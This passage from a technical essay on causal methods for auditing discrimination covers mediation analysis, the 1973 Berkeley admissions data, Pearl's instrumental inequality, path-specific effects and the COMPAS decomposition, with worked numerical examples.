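The police comparison is also narrow. "Black Hispanic" is a single category in the police data, and *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) counts 2,414 stops of men in this category that year. The New York Civil Liberties Union's *Stop-and-Frisk Data* lists 24,319 stops of Black people and 12,489 of Latinx people. The result therefore provides little evidence about most of the Black and Hispanic people whom police stopped, and none about bias in the decision to stop them.

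### Odds ratios and hidden confounders in the results

The income results are odds ratios, so 0.34 does not mean that women are a third as likely as men to earn over $50,000. If 30% of men earned that much, an odds ratio of 0.34 would correspond to 13% of women and one of 0.56 to 19%.

The reported numbers also differ from FACE and FACT, which are differences between average outcomes. Khademi and colleagues include the covariates in their weighted logistic regressions, so the coefficient compares the groups' odds among people with the same covariates. They state that the coefficient is correct if either the weights or the outcome model is correct. This holds for a linear regression with a constant effect, but not in general for a logistic regression.

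Their test on synthetic data could not have exposed such problems. They generated an outcome that was an exact linear function of the covariates, then included those covariates in a linear regression, which gives an estimated effect of zero whatever the weights or matches. The estimates were around 10⁻¹⁶ or smaller, which is computer rounding error, yet two of the four matching estimates were "statistically significant".

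To check for hidden confounding, the researchers used Rosenbaum's Γ, which limits how much an unrecorded trait can change the odds of belonging to one group, and tried values up to 10. On the income data, the full-matching result was robust up to Γ = 4.5, and the other three matching results were robust at every value tried. On the police data, they report that the result was robust up to Γ = 3 for full matching, up to 8.5 for nearest-neighbour matching with a caliper, and at every value tried for the other two methods.

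A Γ of 4.5 would be reassuring if hidden confounding were the main threat to the income result. The police values are much less informative, because a result that starts out non-significant stays that way as Γ increases. They do not measure how much confounding would be needed to hide a bias.

### Husbands, wives and the missing matches

Exact matching found no pairs in either dataset. This is unsurprising for the Adult data, because two people would need the same value of "fnlwgt" to match exactly. This field is a census weight, not a personal characteristic. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the number of people that a record represents. YData's *census report* finds only 24 duplicate rows among the 32,561 records in the dataset's training portion.

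A more serious obstacle is the field for family relationship. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, lists its six values as wife, own child, husband, not in family, other relative and unmarried. Only "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex by definition. According to *PLUTO* (2014), about 62% of the men in the data are married, so the field determines sex for most men. A female husband cannot occur in these records except by mistake. If a clerk recorded one woman as a husband, her propensity score would be close to zero and her weight very large.

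Khademi and colleagues do not list their features, but this field was probably among them. The number 45 equals the six numerical fields plus one indicator for each category of work class, marital status, occupation, relationship and race that remains after removing incomplete records. Their results also show signs of poor overlap:

- Before matching, the average propensity scores of women and men, on the log-odds scale, were 3.35 standard deviations apart.
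- Full matching kept 13,330 women and 15,320 men, so it discarded 17,383 people, or 38% of the total.
- The standard error from weighting was three times as large as the one from full matching, although weighting used more people. A few very large weights would explain this.

The discarded people may well differ from the rest. *PLUTO* reports that among people married to a civilian, 47% of women and 45% of men had high incomes, although women overall had high incomes much less often than men. If full matching mainly discarded married people, its estimate provides little information about a group in which the raw gap favors women. An analyst could avoid some of this loss by dropping the relationship field and keeping marital status, which records whether people are married without revealing their sex.

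Khademi and colleagues note in a footnote that their estimates probably represent direct effects rather than total effects. The covariates include occupation and working hours, which a person's sex can influence, so the odds ratio of 0.56 excludes any disadvantage that affects women's incomes through their occupation or hours.

### Estimation practice in 2025 and 2026

In recent guidance, Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the population before the method. Analysts first decide whether the question concerns everyone, one group or the people for whom there is good overlap, then inspect the propensity scores in each group. Lu and colleagues suggest running overlap weighting as a second analysis even when IPW is the main one, because a large difference between the results is a sign of poor overlap or of effects that vary between strata. They also recommend a table of the weighted covariates,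 so that readers can see whom the estimate describes. For racial disparities, they accept overlap weighting without unconfoundedness, provided that researchers present the result as descriptive, not causal.

Doubly robust methods have become common in fairness research. *PopResume* (2026) uses one to audit AI résumé screeners, and *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) derives another for outcomes that measure the time until an event. Jackson, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications*, extend the idea to estimators with more than two component models, which can still give the right answer when some of the models are wrong. They use these estimators to study how much a health disparity would shrink if both groups of patients received equal treatment. Analysts can also check the weights and models before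 seeing any results, so they aren't tempted to choose weights that give a preferred answer.

There is still no agreed rule for handling extreme scores. In the simulations of *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, the mildest truncation never made estimates less efficient, but stronger truncation sometimes introduced a bias that remained in large samples. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals can fail without any visible sign when the effective sample size is small, and proposes intervals that widen as overlap gets worse. For the technical post with five female applicants, such an interval would be wide because the records contain so little information. Trimming would exclude that post and produce a precise estimate for the other two.

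## Covariates that the attribute itself affects

Khademi and colleagues' covariates included occupation and working hours, which a person's sex can influence. An applicant's choice of post is another such covariate if the question concerns their sex from birth. From here on, A is a person's actual sex rather than the sex an employer perceives, so A may affect the covariates X.

### One difference, two meanings

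The adjustment formula gives the difference

Σ (E[Y | A=1, X=x] − E[Y | A=0, X=x]) × P(X=x).

If X contains all the confounders and nothing that A affects, this sum is the total effect of A. If X is a mediator and there is no confounding, the sum is an average of direct effects, which excludes any effect that passes through X. The sum is zero for the employer with two posts, so the randomly assigned names have a total effect of zero, but for real applicants, zero is only the average direct effect of sex.

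The calculation doesn't show the analyst which case applies. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou's *Counterfactual Fairness* (2020) uses propensity scores to adjust for mediators, though statisticians usually use them to adjust for confounders. It also notes that an effect through any mediator missing from X counts as direct. Whether an effect is direct therefore depends on which mediators X includes. For example, if an employer prefers applicants who have done military service and the records omit service, men's advantage from it will look like a direct effect of sex.

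Direct and total effects can have opposite signs. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first presented in 2001) uses the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, so the pill prevents some by preventing pregnancies. It could lower the number of clots overall and still be dangerous for a woman who would not have become pregnant without it.

Pearl argues that courts in discrimination cases are interested in the direct effect. He quotes a 1996 US appeals court ruling, in which the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and everything else had been the same.

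### Controlled and natural effects

"Everything else the same" can mean two things when sex affects which post someone applies for. To separate them, let Y(a, x) be the decision an applicant would get if they had sex a and applied for post x, and let X(a) be the post they would apply for if they had sex a. The ordinary potential outcome Y(1) is then Y(1, X(1)), the decision an applicant would get as a woman applying for the post she would choose as a woman.

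- The *controlled direct effect* at post x is E[Y(1, x) − Y(0, x)]. Everyone applies for the same post, and only their sex changes.
- The *natural direct effect* is E[Y(1, X(0)) − Y(0, X(0))]. Each person applies for the post they would choose as a man, and the employer treats them first as a woman and then as a man.
- The *natural indirect effect* is E[Y(0, X(1)) − Y(0, X(0))]. The employer treats everyone as a man, and only the choice of post changes.

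Pearl illustrates the difference between controlled and natural direct effects with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug has a controlled direct effect if the patient takes aspirin with or without the drug. But its natural direct effect is zero, because this patient would have taken no aspirin without the drug.

The employer in the earlier example hired 40% of women at both posts, but 60% of men at the easy post and 20% at the hard one. The controlled direct effect of being a woman rather than a man is therefore −20 points at the easy post and +20 at the hard one. Suppose that there is no confounding and that sex influences the choice of post, so that 80% of people would apply for the hard post if they were women but 20% if they were men. The hiring rates for each combination are as follows.

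| | Applying where men apply | Applying where women apply |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as men | 52% | 28% |
| Treated as women | 40% | 40% |

The total effect is 40 − 52 = −12 points. The natural direct effect is also 40 − 52 = −12, and the natural indirect effect is 28 − 52 = −24. The direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total because the number of points lost by applying for the hard post depends on how the employer treats the applicant. Men lose 40 points by applying for it, while women lose none.

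Pearl proved that the total effect equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change, from woman to man. Here the reverse direct effect is 28 − 40 = −12, so the total effect is −24 − (−12) = −12. If the direct effect were the same at every post, reversing the change would only flip its sign, and the total effect would equal the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

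Nabi and Shpitser's *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) defines the indirect effect differently, as E[Y(1, X(1)) − Y(1, X(0))], so that the two parts always sum to the total. For this employer, that indirect effect is 40 − 40 = 0. Two analysts could therefore correctly report indirect effects of −24 and 0 from the same records. The direct effect is likewise ambiguous, since it is −12 points if people apply where men apply and +12 if they apply where women apply. These are the average effects of perceived sex found earlier among men and among women.

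According to Pearl, the natural direct effect is how much men's hiring rate would change if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is the predicted gap that would remain if employers could not find out an applicant's sex. For this employer, the predicted gap is −24 points, assuming the employer would treat every anonymous applicant as it now treats men.

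### The mediation formula

No record shows what happens to someone whom the employer treats as a woman at the post she would have chosen as a man. The *mediation formula* estimates it by combining women's hiring rates with men's choices of post:

Natural direct effect = Σ (E[Y | A=1, X=x] − E[Y | A=0, X=x]) × P(X=x | A=0)

Natural indirect effect = Σ E[Y | A=0, X=x] × (P(X=x | A=1) − P(X=x | A=0))

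For this employer, the first line gives 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 20 = −12 points, and the second gives 60 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −24 points. If the data include confounders C, such as age, the analyst applies the formula within each stratum of C and averages the results.

The formula needs more than consistency and positivity. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four independence assumptions, which have to hold for all values of a, a′ and x:

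1. Y(a, x) ⊥ A | C: no unmeasured confounding between sex and the decision.
2. Y(a, x) ⊥ X | A, C: no unmeasured confounding between the post and the decision.
3. X(a) ⊥ A | C: no unmeasured confounding between sex and the post.
4. Y(a, x) ⊥ X(a′) | C: the decision someone would get with sex a at a given post is unrelated to the post they would choose with sex a′.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* calls these assumptions very strong. The first and third are fairly safe for sex at birth, which is nearly random, but less safe for race. The second is much harder to defend, even if sex is perfectly random, because applicants choose their posts for reasons that may also affect whether they are hired. Controlled direct effects require only the first two.

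The fourth is a "cross-world" assumption. It relates a decision made about someone as a woman to a choice she would make as a man, so no experiment on different groups of people can test it. The analyst can avoid it by changing the question and assigning each person a post at random from the distribution of men's choices, rather than the post that person would have chosen as a man. The formulas stay the same, but the result no longer describes what would happen if people kept their own choices.

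Suppose sex affects people's years of experience, and experience affects both the post they choose and whether they get it. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that in most settings the natural effects are then unidentifiable, even if experience is recorded. The analyst can instead treat experience and the post as one joint mediator and estimate the effect of sex that passes through neither.

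### Berkeley's admissions in 1973

The best-known data with a mediator come from 12,763 sufficiently complete applications for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. The university admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44.3%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (34.6%). In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) calculated that 277 more women would have been admitted if both sexes had had the same chance.

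The faculty of each department mainly decided admissions, so the next step was to look for the departments responsible. Of the 101 departments, 16 had no female applicants or rejected nobody. Of the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a total shortfall of 26 women, and six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, a total shortfall of 64 men. About four of the 85 would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance.

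The shortfall of 277 women could not be traced to individual departments because women tended to apply to the departments that were hardest to get into. Women were almost two thirds of the applicants to English but 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and departments that required more mathematics generally admitted a larger share of their applicants. Bickel and colleagues compare this to a shoal of equally sized fish swimming toward a net, in which the females all try the small mesh and the males all try the large mesh.

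To pool the departments fairly, they multiplied the number of women applying to each one by its overall admission rate and added the results. This predicted that about 1,433 women would be admitted, and the university had admitted 1,493. A difference of 60 or more in either direction would occur by chance with probability 0.003. In each of the four previous years, the number of women admitted was between 4 below and 25 above the prediction, and none of those differences was significant.

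In 1973 the gap reversed within departments, although people often say it disappeared. Bickel and colleagues recognised that biases in opposite directions could cancel in a pooled figure, so they ran a test that combines the departments without regard to direction. That result was significant too (p = 0.029).

*A First Course in Causal Inference* reproduces the counts for the six largest departments.

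| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | +20 points |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | +5 |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | −3 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | +2 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | −4 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | +1 |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% | −14 |

Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, weight each department by its total number of applicants and get admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. The mediation formula instead weights departments by the choices of one sex. The natural direct effect is +7.1 points with men's choices and only +0.1 with women's. Department A explains most of this difference, because it strongly favoured women and attracted 31% of the men but 6% of the women. The natural indirect effect is −14.3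 points, about the same as the overall gap.

Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees seemed "quite fair on the whole" and that the gap arose earlier in life, when women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. That moves the question of fairness to the choice of department. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) raises the possibility that a department advertised its programme in a way that discouraged women. If so, equal admission rates would not show that the department treated women fairly.

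### Kruskal's objection

The statistician William Kruskal objected to the comparison within departments in an exchange with Bickel that appeared in a 1977 book. He pointed out that an unmeasured variable that affects both the choice of department and admission would spoil the comparison, and gave the applicant's state of residence as an example. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) revives the objection and adds the example of technical skill in the department's subject.

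The 1975 paper avoided this problem through its first assumption, that male and female applicants within each discipline were equally well qualified. Bickel and colleagues admitted that this was "clearly false in its most extensive sense", because women were less likely to have prepared in mathematics. Test scores and undergraduate grades might have served as a check, but Bickel and colleagues saw enormous practical difficulties in using them.

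The problem can arise even if women and men are equally qualified as a whole. In the diagram

sex → department ← talent → admission,

the department is a collider, so sex and talent can be associated among people who applied to the same one. Suppose that 200 women and 200 men apply to a university with two departments, and that half of each sex is talented. Men choose a department at random. Women apply to the hard one if they are talented and to the easy one if they are not. Regardless of sex, the hard department admits 60% of talented applicants and 20% of the others, and the easy department admits 90% and 50%.

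| Department | Women applying | Women admitted | Men applying | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 talented | 60 (60%) | 50 talented, 50 others | 30 + 10 = 40 (40%) |
| Easy | 100 others | 50 (50%) | 50 talented, 50 others | 45 + 25 = 70 (70%) |
| Both | 200 | 110 (55%) | 200 | 110 (55%) |

An auditor without data on talent would see women doing 20 points better than men in the hard department and 20 points worse in the easy one. The two committees would appear to have biases that cancel out, although neither considered sex. With data on talent, the auditor could compare talented women with talented men in the hard department (both 60%) and the other women with the other men in the easy one (both 50%).

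The same pattern of choices can hide real discrimination. If the hard department admitted only 40% of talented women, its admission rate would be 40% for both sexes, so it would pass a test of conditional independence.

In Berkeley's department A, the 108 women who applied alongside 825 men may have been unusually well qualified. Their 20-point lead in admission rate could then reflect their qualifications, a preference for women or both, or even qualifications strong enough to outweigh a bias against them.

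### One test when there is no confounding

Bhadane and colleagues compare several definitions of fair admissions, three of which are causal and concern the direct effect:

- *Graphical*: the causal diagram has no arrow from sex to admission.
- *Counterfactual*: in any given department, changing an applicant's sex would not change the decision.
- *Interventional*: the controlled direct effect is zero in every department.

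The first two are equivalent and imply the third. The third does not imply the others, just as equal hiring rates did not establish the sharp null. A committee could toss a fair coin for each applicant, admitting women only on heads and men only on tails. Every decision would depend on sex, but the controlled direct effect would be zero.

Even so, if there is no confounding, testing Y ⊥ A | X is the right test for all three definitions. Each definition implies this conditional independence. If it holds, the data could have come from committees that ignored sex and admitted applicants at the observed rate in each department. Admissions data therefore can't separate the three definitions. If the test rejects conditional independence, admissions were unfair under all three. If it doesn't, admissions may have been fair, but the coin-tossing committee would also pass. Bhadane and colleagues therefore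 call this result "undecidable".

Two other definitions behave differently. A natural direct effect of zero is a weaker requirement, because it is an average over departments and their biases can cancel. Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues defined it in 2017, also covers the path through the choice of department. In this model it implies equal overall admission rates, so Berkeley fails it whatever the committees did. (An appendix to that paper has a version that holds the department fixed, and conditional independence is again the right test for it.)

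Bhadane and colleagues describe the 1975 analysis as finding too little evidence to reject conditional independence. That is true of most departments individually, but the pooled tests rejected it, and so do the data from department A. By Bhadane and colleagues' reasoning, if nothing confounded department and admission, Berkeley's 1973 admissions were unfair under all three definitions, mostly because they favoured women.

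### Pearl's inequality

If talent or anything else unmeasured may affect both department and admission, fair committees no longer imply conditional independence, as the invented university shows. They still imply something that an auditor can check. Without a direct effect, sex influences admission only by changing where people apply. If it also shares no unmeasured causes with department or admission, it is an *instrumental variable*, a variable that affects an outcome only through some treatment, which here is the department. In 1995, Pearl proved that data with an instrumental variable must satisfy

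max over x of Σ_y max over a of P(X=x, Y=y | A=a) ≤ 1.

With two sexes and two possible decisions, this amounts to two conditions for each department x:

P(X=x, Y=1 | A=1) + P(X=x, Y=0 | A=0) ≤ 1

P(X=x, Y=0 | A=1) + P(X=x, Y=1 | A=0) ≤ 1

If sex has no direct effect, whether department x would admit a person doesn't depend on that person's sex. The women who applied there and were admitted are among the women it would admit, so their share of all women is at most the share of women it would admit. Likewise, the men who applied there and were rejected, as a share of all men, are at most the share of men it would reject. Because sex is unrelated to talent in the population, the department would admit the same share of women as of men. The share of women it would admit and the share of men it would reject therefore add up to 1, so the shares who actually applied there and were admitted or rejected,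 respectively, add up to at most 1. The second condition follows in the same way.

The sums below are for the university with talented and other applicants. Each percentage is of all 200 applicants of that sex.

| Department | Women admitted + men rejected | Women rejected + men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30% + 30% = 60% | 20% + 20% = 40% |
| Easy | 25% + 15% = 40% | 25% + 35% = 60% |

All four are below 100%, so the test correctly finds no proof of a direct effect, whereas a test of conditional independence would have flagged both departments.

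Bhadane and colleagues prove that the inequality replaces conditional independence as the test for all three definitions. They also prove a converse for two sexes, two decisions and any finite number of departments. If the data satisfy the inequality, some process without a direct effect could have produced them, so no test that uses only these three variables can be more sensitive.

The same probabilities bound the controlled direct effect in each department. The lower bound is the first sum minus 1, and the upper bound is 1 minus the second sum. The effect lies between −40 and +60 points in the hard department, and between −60 and +40 in the easy one. The true value is zero in both, but the data are also compatible with severe discrimination in either direction.

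### Why Berkeley could not fail the test

Bhadane and colleagues applied the inequality to Berkeley's six largest departments. They used a Bayesian test, drawing a million sets of probabilities in proportion to their plausibility given the admission counts. Every set satisfied the inequality, which puts the probability that it holds above 99.999%. An older test also found no violation. They conclude that, if confounding is possible, the data are not enough to determine whether Berkeley's admissions were fair.

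We can't learn anything about the committees from this near-certainty, because no set of admission decisions could have violated the inequality. Neither sum for a department can be larger than the share of women who applied there plus the share of men who did. Department C at Berkeley had the highest total, 44%, because 32% of the women and 12% of the men applied there. The test would have given the same result if department C had admitted every woman and rejected every man. It would also fail to detect any discrimination by the employer with two posts, because the shares for each post add up to exactly 100%.

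The inequality is more useful when most women and most men apply to the same department. If 90% of each sex applied to one department, a difference in admission rates of more than 11 points would violate the inequality, because too few people would have applied elsewhere for their choice of department to explain a larger gap.

The same limitation applies to a second dataset, which covers 5,239 PhD students at a large Dutch university between 2011 and 2021. In it, 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women graduated cum laude. Unlike Berkeley's gap, this one remained among students in the same field. Bhadane and colleagues report that the result is unfair if nothing confounds field and distinction, and undecidable otherwise. But so few students received the distinction that a violation would have required a single field to contain more than 93% of the men or of the women.

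"Undecidable" here means undecidable if confounding can be arbitrarily strong. For Berkeley's department A, the bounds on the direct effect run from −84 to +80 percentage points, but most of that range is possible only if the women and men who applied differed implausibly. Under the bias formula for an omitted covariate, confounding would have to add 30 points to turn a 10-point disadvantage for women into their observed 20-point lead. A trait that raised the chance of admission by 60 points would produce that bias only if it were 50 points more common among the women, which is hard to believe. But much weaker confounding could hide a small disadvantage in a department with equal admission rates. Berkeley's records are thus decent evidence against severe discrimination by the committees, but weak evidence against mild discrimination.

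## Deciding which covariates and causal routes are legitimate

Even with complete records and no unmeasured confounding, an auditor has to choose which covariates to hold fixed, and this choice can determine the audit's result. Suppose 500 minority and 500 white applicants ask a lender for a loan. The lender doesn't know their race and considers only income and postcode. It approves 90% of high earners from the north of the city and 60% of those from the south. Among low earners, it approves 50% of those from the north and 20% of those from the south. High earners make up 40% of the minority applicants and 60% of the white applicants. At each income level, 20% of minority applicants and 80% of white applicants live in the north.

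| Covariates held fixed | Minority applicants approved | White applicants approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 68% | −26 points |
| Income | 66% (high), 26% (low) | 84% (high), 44% (low) | −18 at both levels |
| Postcode | 66% (north), 36% (south) | 74% (north), 44% (south) | −8 in both areas |
| Income and postcode | Same as white applicants | Same as minority applicants | 0 |

The lender was bound to pass the last test. If a rule uses only the covariates in X and chance, everyone in a stratum has the same probability of approval, so conditional independence holds whatever those covariates are. It would hold even if the lender had chosen postcode as a covariate because most minority applicants live in the south. A test that holds no covariates fixed is too strict, because it treats the whole effect of income as unfair even if people on low incomes cannot repay the loan.

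Adding a covariate can make a fair decision-maker count as unfair. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, imagine a regulator who decides which variables a bank may use despite their association with a protected attribute. The regulator holds these "allowed" variables fixed, changes the applicant's sex and checks whether the decision changes. In one example, the bank approves anyone who has a high salary or low impulsivity. All the women have low salaries and low impulsivity, and all the men have high salaries and high impulsivity, so the bank approves everyone. If no variables are allowed, the bank is fair. If salary is allowed, the regulator holds a woman's salary low and changes her sex, which makes her impulsivity high. The bank then rejects her, so it counts as unfair.

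An allowed variable can also encode a forbidden one. Chockler and Halpern describe a bank that converts salaries into its own currency units and replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women. Holding this "salary" fixed also holds sex fixed, so no man and woman with the same value can be compared.

### Resolving variables and proxies

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) separates legitimate from illegitimate causal routes by labelling variables in a causal diagram. A *resolving variable* is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if a path of arrows leads from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. A *proxy* is a consequence of the attribute that we think should not affect the decision, such as a name.

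The labels "resolving variable" and "proxy" put the burden of proof on different people. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a sceptical view, in which every path from the attribute to the decision is suspect until someone justifies it with a resolving variable, and a benevolent view, in which every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. If race affects where people live, then under the sceptical view a lender must justify using postcode, while under the benevolent view the lender may use it until a critic shows that it should count as a proxy.

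A rule has no *proxy discrimination* if setting the proxy to a different value would not change the distribution of the rule's results. Deleting the proxy from the inputs achieves this only if the proxy does not affect the other inputs. For example, if interviewers take 5 points off applicants with a certain accent, an employer that looks only at interview scores still penalises the accent.

A causal diagram is still needed after the resolving variables have been chosen. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even then, no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Two diagrams can generate the same data even if the attribute acts through a resolving variable in one and bypasses it in the other.

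Both definitions also depend on arrows that lead away from the attribute, which creates a loophole. Suppose that race does not affect where the lender's applicants live, but that family history affects both:

race ← family history → postcode → decision

No path of arrows now runs from race to the decision, so the lender passes both tests even though the gap is still 26 points. Chockler and Halpern close part of this loophole by treating the causes of a sensitive variable as sensitive too. They also check whether the disallowed inputs help predict the sensitive variable among people with the same allowed inputs. The lender would fail this check if only income were allowed, because postcode predicts race well at each income level.

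### Fair and unfair paths

Sometimes the same variable lies on both a fair route and an unfair one. *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, by Nabi and Shpitser, therefore defines discrimination as an effect along particular paths. In its example, an agency hires construction workers. Sex affects strength, which the agency tests and can reasonably require for this work. But sex should not affect hiring directly or through the number of children an applicant has.

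In a similar case, suppose that women spend an average of two more years than men out of work to raise children. Each year out takes 1 point off an applicant's hiring score and 3 points off the strength test. Women score 10 points lower on the test for other reasons, and each test point is worth half a point of the hiring score.

| Route | Effect of being a woman on the score |
|---|---|
| Sex → score | −2 |
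| Sex → years out → score | 2 × (−1) = −2 |
| Sex → years out → strength test → score | 2 × (−3) × 0.5 = −3 |
| Sex → strength test → score | −10 × 0.5 = −5 |
| All routes | −12 |

A *path-specific effect* is the change in the average score if sex changed from man to woman along the chosen routes and stayed the same along the others. If only the last route is fair, the unfair effect is −7 points. If the strength test is a resolving variable, the third route is fair too, and the unfair effect is −4. (The formula that Nabi and Shpitser say the agency should limit covers only the route from sex through the strength test. This appears to be a slip, since they have just called that route reasonable.)

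Kilbertus and colleagues accept that a full treatment would judge every path, but they find this tedious and think their labels cover most cases. Judging each path is worth the effort when people disagree about a case like the third route, where a strength test penalises women for having raised children.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the idea to individuals. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had their protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only. In the Berkeley admissions example, they regard the effect of sex through department choice as fair. If every path counts as unfair, the definition becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out.

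### When the effect of a path cannot be identified

The figure of −4 points relies on a linear model in which each year out has the same effect on everyone. Without such a model, no amount of data can separate the second and third routes. Measuring the second alone would require the score of a woman whose employer sees the years out she would have as a woman, but whose strength reflects the years out she would have as a man, and nobody has both histories.

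Years out of work is then a *recanting witness*, a variable that the attribute affects directly and that lies on both a chosen route and an excluded one. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) credits Avin, Shpitser and Pearl with the general result that, in a diagram without hidden variables, data can identify a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. The result assumes that the unmeasured influences on different variables are independent. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) covers a diagram with the same four routes, where only the two routes through the witness cannot be separated from each other. The agency's data can therefore identify the −7, which includes both of those routes, but not the −4.

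Hidden variables can also prevent identification. If poor health leads to years out of work and also lowers the hiring score, and the records omit health, the direct effect of sex is no longer identifiable. Chiappa and Gillam explain that an effect is not identifiable if the chosen and excluded paths both enter the same group of variables linked by hidden common causes. Here, the years out and the score form such a group. The direct path enters it at the score, and an excluded path enters it at the years out. All three unfair routes together remain identifiable, because the only excluded route first enters through the strength test, which is outside the group.

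Nabi and Shpitser suggest three options for an effect that is not identifiable:

- Measure the hidden variable, or find a good substitute for it.
- Use a larger set of routes whose combined effect is identifiable. This gives an upper limit on the unfair effect only if the effects do not offset each other.
- Calculate bounds. *PC-Fairness* (2019) does this by searching over all the causal models that are compatible with the data.

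They reject other researchers' proposal to delete arrows from the diagram until the effect becomes identifiable, because the altered diagram no longer describes the world in which the discrimination occurs. They are right, but their own experiments face a related objection. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) argues that the Adult income data, which both they and Chiappa used, violate a condition needed to guarantee that the path-specific effects are identifiable.

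### Direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, divide the gap more coarsely into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Someone then decides which parts are acceptable. Because the spurious part is included, the lender can count as unfair under this approach even if race and postcode only share a cause.

Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. The table gives their estimates for Broward County, Florida, as contributions to the gap between non-white and white people.

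| Part of the gap | Predicted high risk | Actual reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.0 points | −0.1 |
| Through past offences and the current charge | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| Associated with age and sex | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Total | 17.5 | 8.2 |

Plečko and Bareinboim suppose that a court accepts differences due to age and sex but nothing else. The direct and indirect parts should then both be zero, but for this tool neither is. Nabi and Shpitser, using data from the same county, assume for illustration that using prior convictions is fair. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) also allows prior offences, but treats age as a protected attribute alongside race. The 7.7 points are therefore unfair on the first view and potentially fair on the other two. Most researchers would object to the direct 6 points.

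Even when a route is accepted, the size of its effect can be limited. Plečko and Bareinboim require the effect of race on the prediction along an accepted route to equal its effect on the actual outcome along that route. Past offences and the current charge add 7.7 points to the gap in predictions but only 5.1 to the gap in reoffending, so the tool may give them too much weight. The limit is useful if the recorded outcome is trustworthy. If police catch a larger share of non-white reoffenders, the 5.1 points are partly due to policing.

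The categories can be too coarse. In Plečko and Bareinboim's analysis of the pay of US government employees, the mediators include education, job details and marital status. An analyst who wants to accept differences due to education but reject those due to marital status cannot judge the indirect part as a whole, and has to return to judging the paths separately.

### Allowable covariates in health research

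In the definition of conditional independence, X both removes confounding and specifies which differences can excuse a gap. A method that John Jackson introduced in 2021, and developed further with colleagues, separates these roles by identifying which covariates are *allowable*, meaning that a difference between groups due to them is judged fair.

Their example concerns patients with high blood pressure, some of whom belong to a historically disadvantaged group. The researchers ask how much of the gap in uncontrolled blood pressure would disappear if doctors were equally ready to intensify both groups' treatment. They sort the covariates into three kinds:

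- *Outcome-allowable* covariates, such as age and sex, define the disparity in health. The two groups are compared as if they had the same ages and the same mix of sexes.
- *Intervention-allowable* covariates, such as initial blood pressure, are proper grounds for deciding who gets more treatment.
- *Non-allowable* covariates, such as neighbourhood disadvantage, help the analyst estimate the effect of treatment but do not excuse any difference.

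Suppose that, after adjustment for age and sex, 40% of the disadvantaged group and 30% of the advantaged group have uncontrolled blood pressure. At every initial blood pressure, doctors intensify treatment for 50% of disadvantaged patients and 70% of advantaged patients. If intensifying treatment lowers every patient's risk of uncontrolled blood pressure by 20 percentage points, raising the disadvantaged group's treatment rate to 70% would lower its risk by 0.2 × 20 = 4 points and reduce the disparity from 10 points to 6.

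An analyst who added neighbourhood to X would compare only patients from equally deprived areas, and might find almost no disparity. Here, neighbourhood affects only the estimated treatment effect. Separating covariates by role in this way would also help in studies of lending or hiring, where researchers often adjust for everything they have recorded and interpret the remaining disparity as unfair.

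### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and business necessity

US law has two main doctrines of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that appears neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Plečko and Bareinboim associate disparate treatment with direct effects and disparate impact with indirect and spurious effects. They express *business necessity*, the usual defence against a disparate impact claim, as a list of acceptable causal routes.

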